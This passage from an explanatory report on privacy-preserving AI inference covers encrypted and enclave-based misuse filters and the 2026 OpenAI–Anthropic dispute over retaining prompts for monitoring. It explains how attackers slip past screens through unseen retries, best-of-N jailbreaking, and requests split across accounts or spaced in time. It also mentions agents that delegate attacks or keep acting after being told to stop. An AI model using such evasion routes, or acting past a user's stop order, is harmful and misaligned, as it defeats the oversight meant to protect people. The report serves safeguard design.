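so the gate opens fully. Whether anyone could force such a score in HE-Guardrail is unknown. The server could demand a zero-knowledge proof that each ciphertext contains a genuine prompt, at the price of more computation on both sides.

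The user's privacy also depends on the server being honest. A provider could secretly block every question about caffeine and identify who had asked one by watching which accounts immediately sent another request, all without breaking the encryption.

### Attempts the provider never hears about

When HE-Guardrail refuses a prompt, only the user finds out, and she can reword it and try again. If each new wording had an independent 7.1% chance of success, the average for attacks against Llama Guard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 52% of the time, and at least one of thirty about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. An ordinary provider could see the refusals and suspend the account after several of them.

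The provider can still count an account's requests, so it could limit every account to ten a day, for example. This would slow attackers down, but it would slow honest customers equally, because the provider can't tell whether someone is repeatedly trying to get help with a nerve agent or asking about caffeine. For now, each answer takes hours, which probably limits retries more than a daily cap would.

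The provider can't add a flag on its own either, because only the user can decrypt the verdict. It could require the user's software to send back the value of $g$ with a proof of honest decryption, but this, like any flag, would give up strict query privacy.

The filter would also be harder to improve. On an ordinary API, a provider that discovers a new jailbreak can search its logs for other uses of it and train the filter on them. With encrypted prompts, it has to rely on its own testers, public reports and whatever users choose to send in. Min and colleagues point out that when a multi-turn attack gets past the filter on an ordinary service, staff can at least inspect the conversation. Wrong refusals would also go unnoticed. If the filter blocked a doctor's question about treating nerve-agent poisoning, the provider would learn of the mistake only if the doctor complained and revealed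 the prompt.

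## Screening inside hardware that the operator cannot read

Homomorphic encryption is slow because the server has to compute on encrypted data. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, decrypts the prompt only inside an isolated part of the computer whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read. The model and the classifier can then work on unencrypted text at close to normal speed.

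*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists three properties of such an environment. The hardware keeps all other software, even the operating system, out of the enclave's memory. It disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to inspect a running program. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program is running.

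### How a phone checks a distant computer

Isolation alone would not help the chemist, because the provider could run a program in the enclave that copies her prompt to a disk outside it. Attestation lets her phone check the program before sending anything. The check uses a fingerprint, a short number computed from the program's files that changes if anyone alters a single character. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes how this works for AI features in its messaging app:

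1. The phone sends the enclave a fresh random number.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The processor signs a report that covers the software's fingerprint, the random number and the enclave's public key. Each chip has its own signing key, and the chip's maker, AMD, vouches for that key.
4. The phone checks the signatures and the random number. It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the software's fingerprint in a log, and that Meta has not withdrawn that version.
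5. The phone opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the enclave's private key can complete, and sends the prompt.
6. The enclave runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and keeps no copy of either.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report, and the public key prevents it from putting an ordinary computer between the phone and the enclave. If the provider adds a line of code that saves prompts, the fingerprint changes. The provider then has to record the new version in the log, where outsiders can notice it, or phones will not connect.

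Language models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those too. In Meta's system, the enclave checks a similar signed report from the graphics processor and encrypts the data it sends to it.

### What the code lets out

A classifier inside the enclave can read the prompt and answer together and use the model's activations, so the provider can run the same screens as on an ordinary API. Unlike on an ordinary API, the attested code determines what leaves the enclave, and therefore who learns the verdict.

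The code acts as a blind gate if it sends a refusal to the chemist and nothing to the provider. The provider must also be unable to infer the verdict from the amount of encrypted traffic, so Meta designed its system to hide from the company how much data passes between the enclave's main program and its classifiers.

The code can also send the provider only a flag. As discussed earlier, users would then need to know which rule applies and whether it is the same for everyone. Attestation assures them that the rule is the same for everyone, because every phone checks the software against the same log. Users can know what the rule is only if the provider publishes it.

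### Why the impossibility theorem no longer applies

Suppose the provider loads the aspirin and caffeine answers into an enclave. The chemist encrypts her choice and sends it to the enclave, which returns the answer she chose and erases her choice. This is oblivious transfer with a single provider, which seems to contradict the theorem.

The proof assumed that there were two parties and that the provider's view did not depend on the choice. If the enclave counts as part of the provider, the second assumption is false, because the choice is visible inside the enclave. If the enclave counts as separate, there are three parties, and it resembles the second organisation in a non-collusion scheme, except that it sits in the provider's own building and the chip maker vouches for its independence.

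The chemist's privacy is conditional and only partly computational. Someone with unlimited computing power could break the encrypted connection, and her prompt exists as readable text inside a chip, where no hard mathematical problem protects it.

First, she has to trust the chip maker. Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid attestations for any software without having the chip. Meta's design does not try to defend against collusion with its hardware vendors.

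She also has to trust the code. Trail of Bits concludes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that developers must include all critical data in the fingerprint and never trust anything left out of it. If the fingerprint omitted a logging setting, for instance, the provider could turn logging on without the phone detecting the change. The running program must also match the source code that outsiders have read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest making the build reproducible, so that anyone can compile the source and compare the result.

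Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* explains that the features needed to share encrypted memory with AI processors are not yet well established. Until they are, the company would also rely on its computing suppliers to physically secure the data centres.

If an enclave erases a prompt, attackers cannot later use a hardware flaw to recover it from the enclave. But someone who recorded the encrypted connection could still read the prompt if they broke the encryption.

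### What companies have built

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and laptops, and Google announced Private AI Compute in 2025, which runs on Google's own AI chips. Both companies designed these systems to keep their staff from reading requests. Apple's system passes on eight bits of fraud-detection information when it issues access tokens, and as of late 2025 Apple had not said what those bits represent.

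Meta launched a chatbot of this kind in May 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), nobody, including Meta, can read an Incognito Chat, and Meta does not save the conversations. The service runs on Private Processing. Phones use anonymous credentials to prove they are running a genuine copy of WhatsApp, and an outside relay hides each phone's network address while the phone is being assigned to an enclave. Meta can see approved log entries and general measurements such as processor load.

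Web search is an exception, because when a prompt needs current information, the model writes a search query and the enclave sends it to Meta in plain text. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not attach the user's identity, and lets users turn search off. But 500 characters is still enough to name the compound a drug company is working on.

Private Processing can screen text inside the enclave. Its logged components include thresholds for "integrity checks". The security firm NCC Group (2025), which audited WhatsApp's message summaries, reviewed the instructions for an "Output Guard" model. A Meta representative said the AI in Incognito Chat refuses problematic questions or steers the conversation elsewhere. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, a commentary on the launch, notes that the representative did not mention human review or flags.

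Incognito Chat therefore appears to be a blind gate. Like HE-Guardrail, it lets refused users try again without the provider noticing, but each attempt takes seconds instead of hours. Meta's credentials limit how often a phone can connect, though the limit can't depend on what the user asks.

The company Tinfoil runs openly published models in enclaves. In its Tinfoil Chat service, a program inside the enclave checks the model's answers against part of the company's usage policy. If an answer breaks the policy, the enclave releases a one-bit flag and the conversation's ID number, which Tinfoil links to the user's account. The text and the type of violation stay inside the enclave. Tinfoil's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says that repeated violations can lead to suspension or a ban.

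Tinfoil does not screen requests to its API. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* says that no abuse-monitoring, debugging or support path captures readable prompts or answers. A user who wants to avoid the flag can use the API instead. This matters less than it would if the models were secret, because anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run them without a screen.

Even on the API, Tinfoil sees the account, the network address, and the number of tokens in each prompt and answer. It uses the token counts for billing, but they also make what it sees differ slightly from prompt to prompt. For example, a very short answer may indicate that the model refused.

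Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar service for businesses, Model Vault Encrypted, which gives each customer dedicated machines. The document lists protections against spying and tampering but no misuse screen.

Anthropic's design, which is research rather than a product, would protect both the model's weights and the prompts. A key server would release the decryption key for the weights only to software that has passed attestation, and a small program called a loader would decrypt the weights and the prompts. Anthropic suggests that the loader might one day refuse to run the model unless a safety classifier has signed the request. Someone who took over the surrounding servers would then still be unable to run the model without the screen. In Anthropic's outline, an API server also decrypts each prompt before the loader does, so that server would need equally strong protection.

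| Design | What the operator can see | Misuse screen | After detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Incognito Chat | Approved logs, traffic, web searches | Inside the enclave | Refusal or change of subject |
| Tinfoil Chat | Account, traffic, token counts, flags | Inside the enclave, on answers | One-bit flag; possible ban |
| Tinfoil API | Account, traffic, token counts | None | – |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Timing, message sizes, model used | None described | – |
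| Anthropic's research design | Depends on how it protects the API server | Possible signature from a classifier | Model would not run |

### The cost in speed

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, Stanford, May 2025) measured how much an enclave slows a language model on one Nvidia H100 processor. For a model with 32 billion weights and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the enclave added less than 1% to the response time. Fully encrypted generation is thousands of times slower than ordinary generation.

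The delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between the main processor and the graphics processor, including each instruction to start a calculation. The arithmetic runs at normal speed. A large model does more arithmetic per instruction, so the delay matters less. With short prompts, the enclave cut queries per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion weights but by only 0.3% for the one with 32 billion. The slowdown was larger when the processor handled 32 or more requests at once.

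Attestation adds another two to six seconds at the start of each chat. If answers are 200 tokens long, the first answer would take roughly two to four times as long as on an ordinary server, and later ones would take about the usual time.

These figures come from a prototype that still required users to trust Microsoft, whose cloud service ran it. The largest models need many processors, and encrypting the links between them could add overhead that tests on a single processor wouldn't measure.

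### Inspecting the process instead of the chats

Gloria Z's 2026 essay argues that preventing misuse may not require anyone to monitor users' chats. A regulator could instead require every request to pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log, and the hardware could attest that the required software is running. Z wrote the essay during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, but it does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

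Like the chemist's phone, an auditor would then request an attestation and compare the fingerprint with software it had reviewed. It would never receive a prompt. If a filter flagged a conversation, a second enclave could decide what to do about it under its own published rules. The auditor could also check that a government was not using the system for surveillance.

This would be an improvement on a provider's promise to screen, but it would prove only what one enclave is running. Gloria Z acknowledges that the same machine could run a second enclave without the filters, and that neither enclave could detect the other. The chemist's privacy would be safe because her phone would not connect to the unapproved enclave. But to show that nobody can use the model without a filter, an auditor would also have to account for all the other computing in the data centre.

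This gap is most serious when the auditor distrusts the provider, as under an international treaty. A company that wants to screen its own customers has little reason to run a second, unfiltered service for them.

### Who controls the rule

Even if the process is sound, researchers keep finding flaws in this kind of hardware. The public attacks generally need physical access, which the operator of a data centre has.

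The rule may also be secret. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* objects that if an enclave sends flagged messages to human reviewers, users can't tell in advance which messages will be flagged. A language model used as a classifier doesn't follow a fixed set of rules, and its decision can change with the wording, the context or an update. For example, someone worried about a medicine might not know whether her question will count as drug-related. Once a flagged message leaves the enclave, a court can demand it and a hacker can steal it.

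Attestation helps only partly. Meta logs fingerprints of its models and system prompts (the standing instructions it gives them) but keeps their contents private. If Meta secretly added caffeine to a list of forbidden topics, someone checking the log could see that something had changed but not what. Meta also releases a new version of the enclave's base software every week, so a suspicious change would be one of many.

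*Auditor in a box* proposes audits in which the classifier is an openly published model, and both sides can test an identical copy as much as they like. The chemist could then find out whether her prompts would trigger a flag. Someone looking for a way to ask about nerve agents without being flagged could also test prompts, which is why providers prefer to keep their classifiers secret. As a compromise, independent testers could examine a secret classifier and publish its error rates, but users would have to trust the testers.

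Sending only one bit, as Tinfoil does, avoids handing over the text but makes mistakes harder to correct. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 10,000 was harmful, only about 8% of flags were right. Staff who see only a bit and an ID number can't tell which flags are right. The user could show them the conversation, but someone who really had asked about a nerve agent would be unlikely to. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's 2026 talk on OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals and software updates among the difficulties of such systems.

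The provider can also change what the enclave reports. Attestation proves that the enclave runs the logged version, whatever that version does. If a later release sent the category of each violation, or the whole prompt, phones would accept it as long as the provider had logged it. Tinfoil argues that nobody could force it to install a backdoor unnoticed, because its code is open source and any new version would appear in a public log. Users could then object or leave, but the log would not stop a government from ordering the change openly.

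Anthropic is exploring a stronger check in which outside parties would validate the code and run their own key servers. If an enclave needed a key from one of them to decrypt prompts, the provider could not add a reporting rule without that party's agreement. The chemist would again depend on two organisations not colluding, but the second would only review software and release keys, not help run the model.

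## Misuse spread over many requests, and the 2026 dispute over keeping prompts

Most of the screens described so far check one prompt or one conversation at a time. Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests, which requires keeping a record of them. In 2026, this requirement led to a dispute between providers and customers whose contracts promised zero data retention (ZDR).

### Attacks that look harmless in pieces

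Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A consultant who tests companies' defences might ask any of these questions for work, so there is little basis for blocking them when a classifier checks each conversation separately.

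Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of ten questions is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anybody else. After one question, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is 0.03%. If the questions are independent, each further one triples the odds, and after ten the odds are

$$\frac{3^{10}}{9{,}999} \approx 5.9 \text{ to } 1,$$

or a probability of about 86%. But if the attacker divides the questions among five accounts, each account sends only two, and the probability for each is 0.09%. The independence assumption flatters the monitor, because the honest consultant may well ask all ten questions in one afternoon.

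Repeated probing leaves a different pattern in the requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic cites, an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request. As with the encrypted filters, even a small chance of success per attempt adds up when the filter judges each attempt separately.

Prompts sent with stolen credentials may not break any rule individually. A thief with a hospital's account key can send requests under the hospital's name, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that such requests look ordinary one at a time. To spot the theft, the provider has to compare them with what the hospital usually sends.

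AI agents make it easier to divide up an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An agent can also cause harm that its user never intended, such as by continuing to act after the user has told it to stop. OpenAI lists this behaviour among the problems that may show only over a series of interactions.

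Neither company, in announcing its new monitoring system, gave a figure for how much misuse the system catches that single-request checks miss. The closest measurement comes from Min and colleagues, who found that Llama Guard almost never stopped attacks spread over several turns of one conversation. Attacks spread over separate sessions should be even harder for such a filter to stop, since it never receives the earlier parts.

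### What a monitor has to remember

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some information. How much it has to keep depends on the attack.

A count of refusals may be enough to detect best-of-N attempts from one account, since hundreds of blocked prompts in an hour are suspicious whatever their content. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for zero-retention customers to enforce its usage policy, so these attempts are a rather weak argument for keeping the text too. The argument is stronger if the attacker uses 300 accounts. Each account then has a single refusal, and the provider has to compare the wording to discover that they all sent versions of the same prompt.

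Classifier scores don't help with Houze's example, because both questions score low. A detail such as the target company's name may connect them, but the provider can't know in advance which detail will matter. It needs either the text or a summary detailed enough to include it, and a person or system must be able to read that record later. Stored text also lets the provider search for earlier uses of an attack it has only just discovered.

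The longer a provider stores prompts, the more slowly an attacker has to ask questions to avoid detection. Someone who asks one of the ten questions every five days never has more than six of them in a 30-day record. Six questions from one account raise the probability that the user is an attacker to only about 7%. Anthropic says it needs to store data for a "meaningful period of time", but as Help Net Security points out, it doesn't argue that 30 days is the right number.

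### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models, then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them longer.

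The rule did not affect consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Customers with a zero-retention agreement could use older models as before. To use the new ones, they had to turn on retention for at least one workspace, a separately managed part of their account, but could leave it off in the others. Anthropic says a request to Fable 5 returns an error if retention is off.

Automated systems scan the stored conversations, and approved Anthropic reviewers can open any that are flagged through the logged procedure described at the start. For customers who buy the models through Amazon or Google, the data stays with that cloud company.

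Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It nevertheless called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

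### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

A competitor declined to follow within about a week. On 19 August OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero retention with its most capable models, and it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across related requests. OpenAI describes it roughly like this:

1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls.
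2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and choose whether to show OpenAI anything.

The early testers included Microsoft and the data-software company Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December it did not appear to have published the paper or announced a wider launch.

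### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials.

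EFS gives a customer three options: keeping the stored conversations in its own cloud account, encrypting them with its own keys, and turning off human review by Anthropic. Flags go to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond.

Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention, which Anthropic said would make the transition smooth. The exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August statement that retention was essential, though large companies it has approved probably pose less risk than the average account.

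Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta on 24 November. According to Pogorelec, when the software detects a potential threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the Safety Case from the company's cloud storage or feed it into the system the team uses for other security alerts. To read the conversations, the team has to look them up in its own records.

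Anthropic says the 30-day requirement still applies to these models, and under EFS the data goes to the customer's storage. The Stack, a technology publication, reported in September that customers would store it under their own retention policies. If a customer could shorten the period, attackers would not have to spread their requests over as long a time.

Customers pay their cloud company for the storage and also lose some features. Under EFS with zero retention, Anthropic's batch-processing service doesn't accept new batches. Customers that use their own key can't get answers in a guaranteed data format from the newest models. Non-enterprise subscribers who use these models remain under the June rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

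| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic by default | The customer | The customer |
| What scans the content | Automated systems | Automated systems | Automated systems |
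| Who receives the flag | Anthropic | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who may open the conversations | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Last announced as a preview | Public beta |

### What the providers' systems still read

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that "our employees can't see it" is a different claim from "our systems can't see it". The monitoring software has to decrypt conversations to look for an attack in them, wherever they are stored. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but it does not explain in its August post how the software uses those keys. Anthropic doesn't explain this for EFS in its September announcement either.

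EFS might work like Anthropic's existing option for customer-managed keys. According to Anthropic, the key in that option stays in the customer's cloud account, Anthropic's software uses it there, and the cloud company's audit log records each use. If EFS works the same way, a customer can see that the software has opened a record and can withdraw the key, but the log would not show what the software did with the text after decrypting it.

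It is also unclear from the announcements where the EFS software runs. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which could mean it runs on the customer's side. But Anthropic warns customers that they may pay for moving data out of their cloud accounts, and Pogorelec writes that only automated systems on the provider's side have access to the conversations. These descriptions suggest that at least some of the reading happens on the provider's machines.

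Enclaves could restrict what the software does. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, presents attestation and isolated hardware as ways to run safety checks without routine human access. OpenAI may well use them in Private Safety Processing, though its August post doesn't mention them.

Neither design would give the chemist query privacy, however well the provider protected the stored copies, because her prompt must still reach the model in readable form. Even with zero retention, the provider has a readable copy for a few seconds, and query privacy requires that it never have one.

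Some EFS customers buy Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed version of Google's cloud service. The cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays in its environment. This may hide the prompt from Anthropic, but Amazon or Google has a readable copy. In a non-collusion scheme, each company would hold only a share that is meaningless on its own.

The new designs do greatly reduce what the provider's staff can learn. If OpenAI used eight categories and four levels of severity, a flag could take 32 values and would carry at most five bits of information about the content, while a 1,000-token prompt can contain 17,000 bits. The staff would also know which account it came from. They see little more than a flag, much as in the enclave designs, but without attestation a customer has only the company's word that nothing else gets out.

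### Who should examine the evidence

The security argument for keeping readable conversations is that a flag is seldom enough to tell whether someone is doing wrong. The consultant and the attacker in Houze's example may send the same questions, and someone reading the surrounding conversation might find the contract that authorises the test. When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags. Anthropic accepts that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

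A provider's reviewers can also recognise a campaign against many customers, while a bank's reviewers see only the part that involves the bank. If the provider can't read the flagged conversations, it has less to learn from. According to Pogorelec, under EFS the provider does not train models or classifiers on the stored conversations.

Customers generally accepted the need for monitoring but objected to outsiders doing the reviewing. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports of a drug's side effects, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. Letting Anthropic store this material would have required them to notify their own customers and change contracts. The Next Web adds that storage by the provider is awkward for European customers to approve under data-protection law and the rules for health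 and financial records.

A thief can also steal a stored copy, and a court can demand it. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never had their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. Either way, a court can order the customer itself to hand them over.

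According to Gogia, the disagreement is about who holds the evidence. Under the June rule, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself. OpenAI's design leaves the investigation to the customer and gives the provider an alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, and it appears to have gone further than OpenAI on flags.

Help Net Security notes that the customer, who now holds the evidence, also has to staff the alert queue. Large banks already employ people to investigate suspicious activity by their own staff, and banks had an important part in designing EFS. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, helped define who would hold the data and the keys. Most customers have far fewer people for this work. A small hospital could receive an accurate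 warning on Friday evening and have nobody to read it until Monday.

### When the customer is the misuser

Sending a flag to the customer works well if somebody has stolen its account key, because the customer knows whether its own employees sent the overnight requests and can cancel the key at once. The customer also has good reason to investigate an employee who is planning an attack, or an agent that has broken into one of its databases.

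None of this helps if the customer itself is behind the attack. The warning then goes to the attackers and may help them work out what triggered it. OpenAI's customers also receive full alerts, but OpenAI gets the category and severity and can suspend the account. Anthropic's September announcement does not say whether Anthropic receives a copy of the flags under EFS. Its ordinary classifiers can still refuse individual requests, but an attack split into harmless-looking pieces is designed to get past them.

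Both companies limit their schemes to eligible customers, which reduces this problem. A large bank is unlikely to use its own account to plan a cyberattack. A criminal could still set up a respectable-looking company, or buy one that a provider has already approved. Other approved customers build products on the model and sell them to thousands of users. Any misuse then usually comes from one of those users, so the customer can investigate if its contracts allow it to read what its users wrote.

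A dishonest customer who controls storage can also withdraw the key or delete the incriminating records. To detect deleted or changed records without keeping the text, the provider could keep a fingerprint of every record, computed with a random number so that nobody can identify a short prompt by testing guesses. If a record disappeared or changed, the provider could suspend access to the model.

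Separate storage may also make it harder to connect misuse across different customers' accounts. If an attacker steals access keys from five companies and sends two of the ten questions through each, seeing all ten together requires combining records from five storage accounts, each with its own set of encryption keys. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention misuse across accounts as a reason for their systems, but neither company said in its announcement whether the software can combine records from different customers.

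### Appeals and the exception for abuse images

A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can look up the conversation in its own records and send OpenAI the relevant parts. OpenAI's staff start with only a category and a severity, so they depend on what the customer chooses to show. A guilty customer could leave out the worst messages or rewrite them. The same fingerprints would let OpenAI check that the records were genuine and that none were missing from the sequence.

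An innocent customer may find it harder to appeal. A law firm wrongly flagged for planning a fraud might need to disclose a client's confidential defence to clear itself, and its duty to the client may forbid that. Anthropic's announcement describes no appeals procedure for EFS. An appeals procedure is less necessary while the customer makes the decision, but it would matter if Anthropic suspended an account because of a pattern the customer considered innocent.

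OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as suspected child sexual abuse for manual review and reporting, even for zero-retention customers. The company says American law requires it and other providers of frontier models to report apparent material of this kind. It also works with the police and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, to improve detection and reporting, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026).

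Under the exception, OpenAI's staff can see a confidential image that was falsely matched, such as a medical photograph from a children's hospital. Anthropic's older zero-retention terms also have exceptions, for flagged content and for material the law requires it to keep.

American law requires providers to report apparent abuse material that they know about, but not to search for it. Offering strict query privacy, which prevents a provider from seeing what its customers send, would therefore not in itself break this law. The provider would make far fewer reports, though, because it would learn of such images only when somebody told it about them.
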